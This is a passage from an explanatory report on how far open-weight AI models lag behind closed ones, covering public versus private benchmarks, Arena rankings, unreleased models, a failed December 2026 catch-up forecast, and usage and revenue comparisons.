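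### Why the lag depends on the test

Open models have trailed closed ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones, whose questions developers cannot access. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1.

Amazon's results for its new model, Ergo, show the same pattern. K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE. Amazon also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4, K3.1 Pro 58.6 and Mistral Large 4 39.4. Ergo's 20-point loss to Opus 5.5 is more convincing because Amazon chose the test and might be expected to favor its own model. Anthropic had also released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, by then.

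Since its October revision, the Artificial Analysis index has also based 60% of its score on tests with private questions or answers. One of these, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest among open models, with 28% compared with 46% for Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro therefore scored no more than 28%, although it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

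Some of the difference comes from the subject rather than secrecy. The newsletter Interconnects expected open models to stay close in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. It also warned that an average can hide one very poor result. K3.1 Pro has at least two weak areas. It scored 34% on a test of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 37% on a revised Humanity's Last Exam, where Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

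Estimates of open models' lag in cybersecurity fall in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

The difference between open and closed models is fairly small when people vote on answers in conversation. In mid-November the Arena ranking had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Kimi K3 in 22nd place with 1,488, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). With a 39-point gap, voters would prefer Gemini's answer to K3's about 56% of the time. The newer K3.1 Pro was in 29th place, a few points below K3, so its gains on agent tasks had not made people like its answers more.

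### Unreleased models

All these comparisons measure from a closed model's release, but its developer has usually had it for months by then. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days to release Fable 5, assuming that the underlying model, Mythos, finished training in mid-February.

Measuring the lag from the end of training rather than from release could add nearly four months, roughly doubling Epoch AI's May estimate. The actual increase would be smaller because open developers also take time to prepare a release. The change would affect the size of the lag more than its trend, since closed labs were already holding models back in 2023.

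Some systems never enter the comparison at all. Epoch AI's list includes AI co-mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, but gives it no score.

### The forecast for December 3, 2026

Open models' lag behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag and found that it would reach zero around December 3.

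He did not trust the result much. When he repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag grew moderately.

For four days in October, the headline forecast looked good. Willison reported that only Opus 5.5 scored higher than K3.1 Pro. If Opus 5.5 was the first closed model to reach 55, the lag at that score was 31 days, or 43 days counting to the date Moonshot promised the weights. Franzen ranked K3.1 Pro fourth instead of second, so the lag may have been longer. Then the new version of the index put K3.1 Pro 12 points behind.

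No open model had caught up by that date. Ergo came out two days earlier, and EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported on December 4 that it ranked 32nd overall on an index of agent tasks and fourth among open models. Dborin's other finding, a steady lag of around five months, has held up better. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly put the closed frontier about six months ahead and said this had been true for several years.

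### Use and revenue

People now use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. That was twice the daily volume that OpenAI's paid developer interface had handled at the end of March. The comparison shows rapid growth but does not give open models' share of the market, because it leaves out ChatGPT and OpenAI's competitors, and the two figures are months apart.

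Closed labs still lead in revenue. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same tasks, which could eventually push prices down. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

The cheapest open models sell at a 90% discount to closed ones, and at that price, doing half of the work would earn open models only 9% of the revenue. Tunguz found that the typical leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. At that discount, half of the work would earn about 46% of the revenue.

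Closed labs have also cut prices. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, but Willison points out that it costs the same as OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, while K3.1 Pro scored 46.
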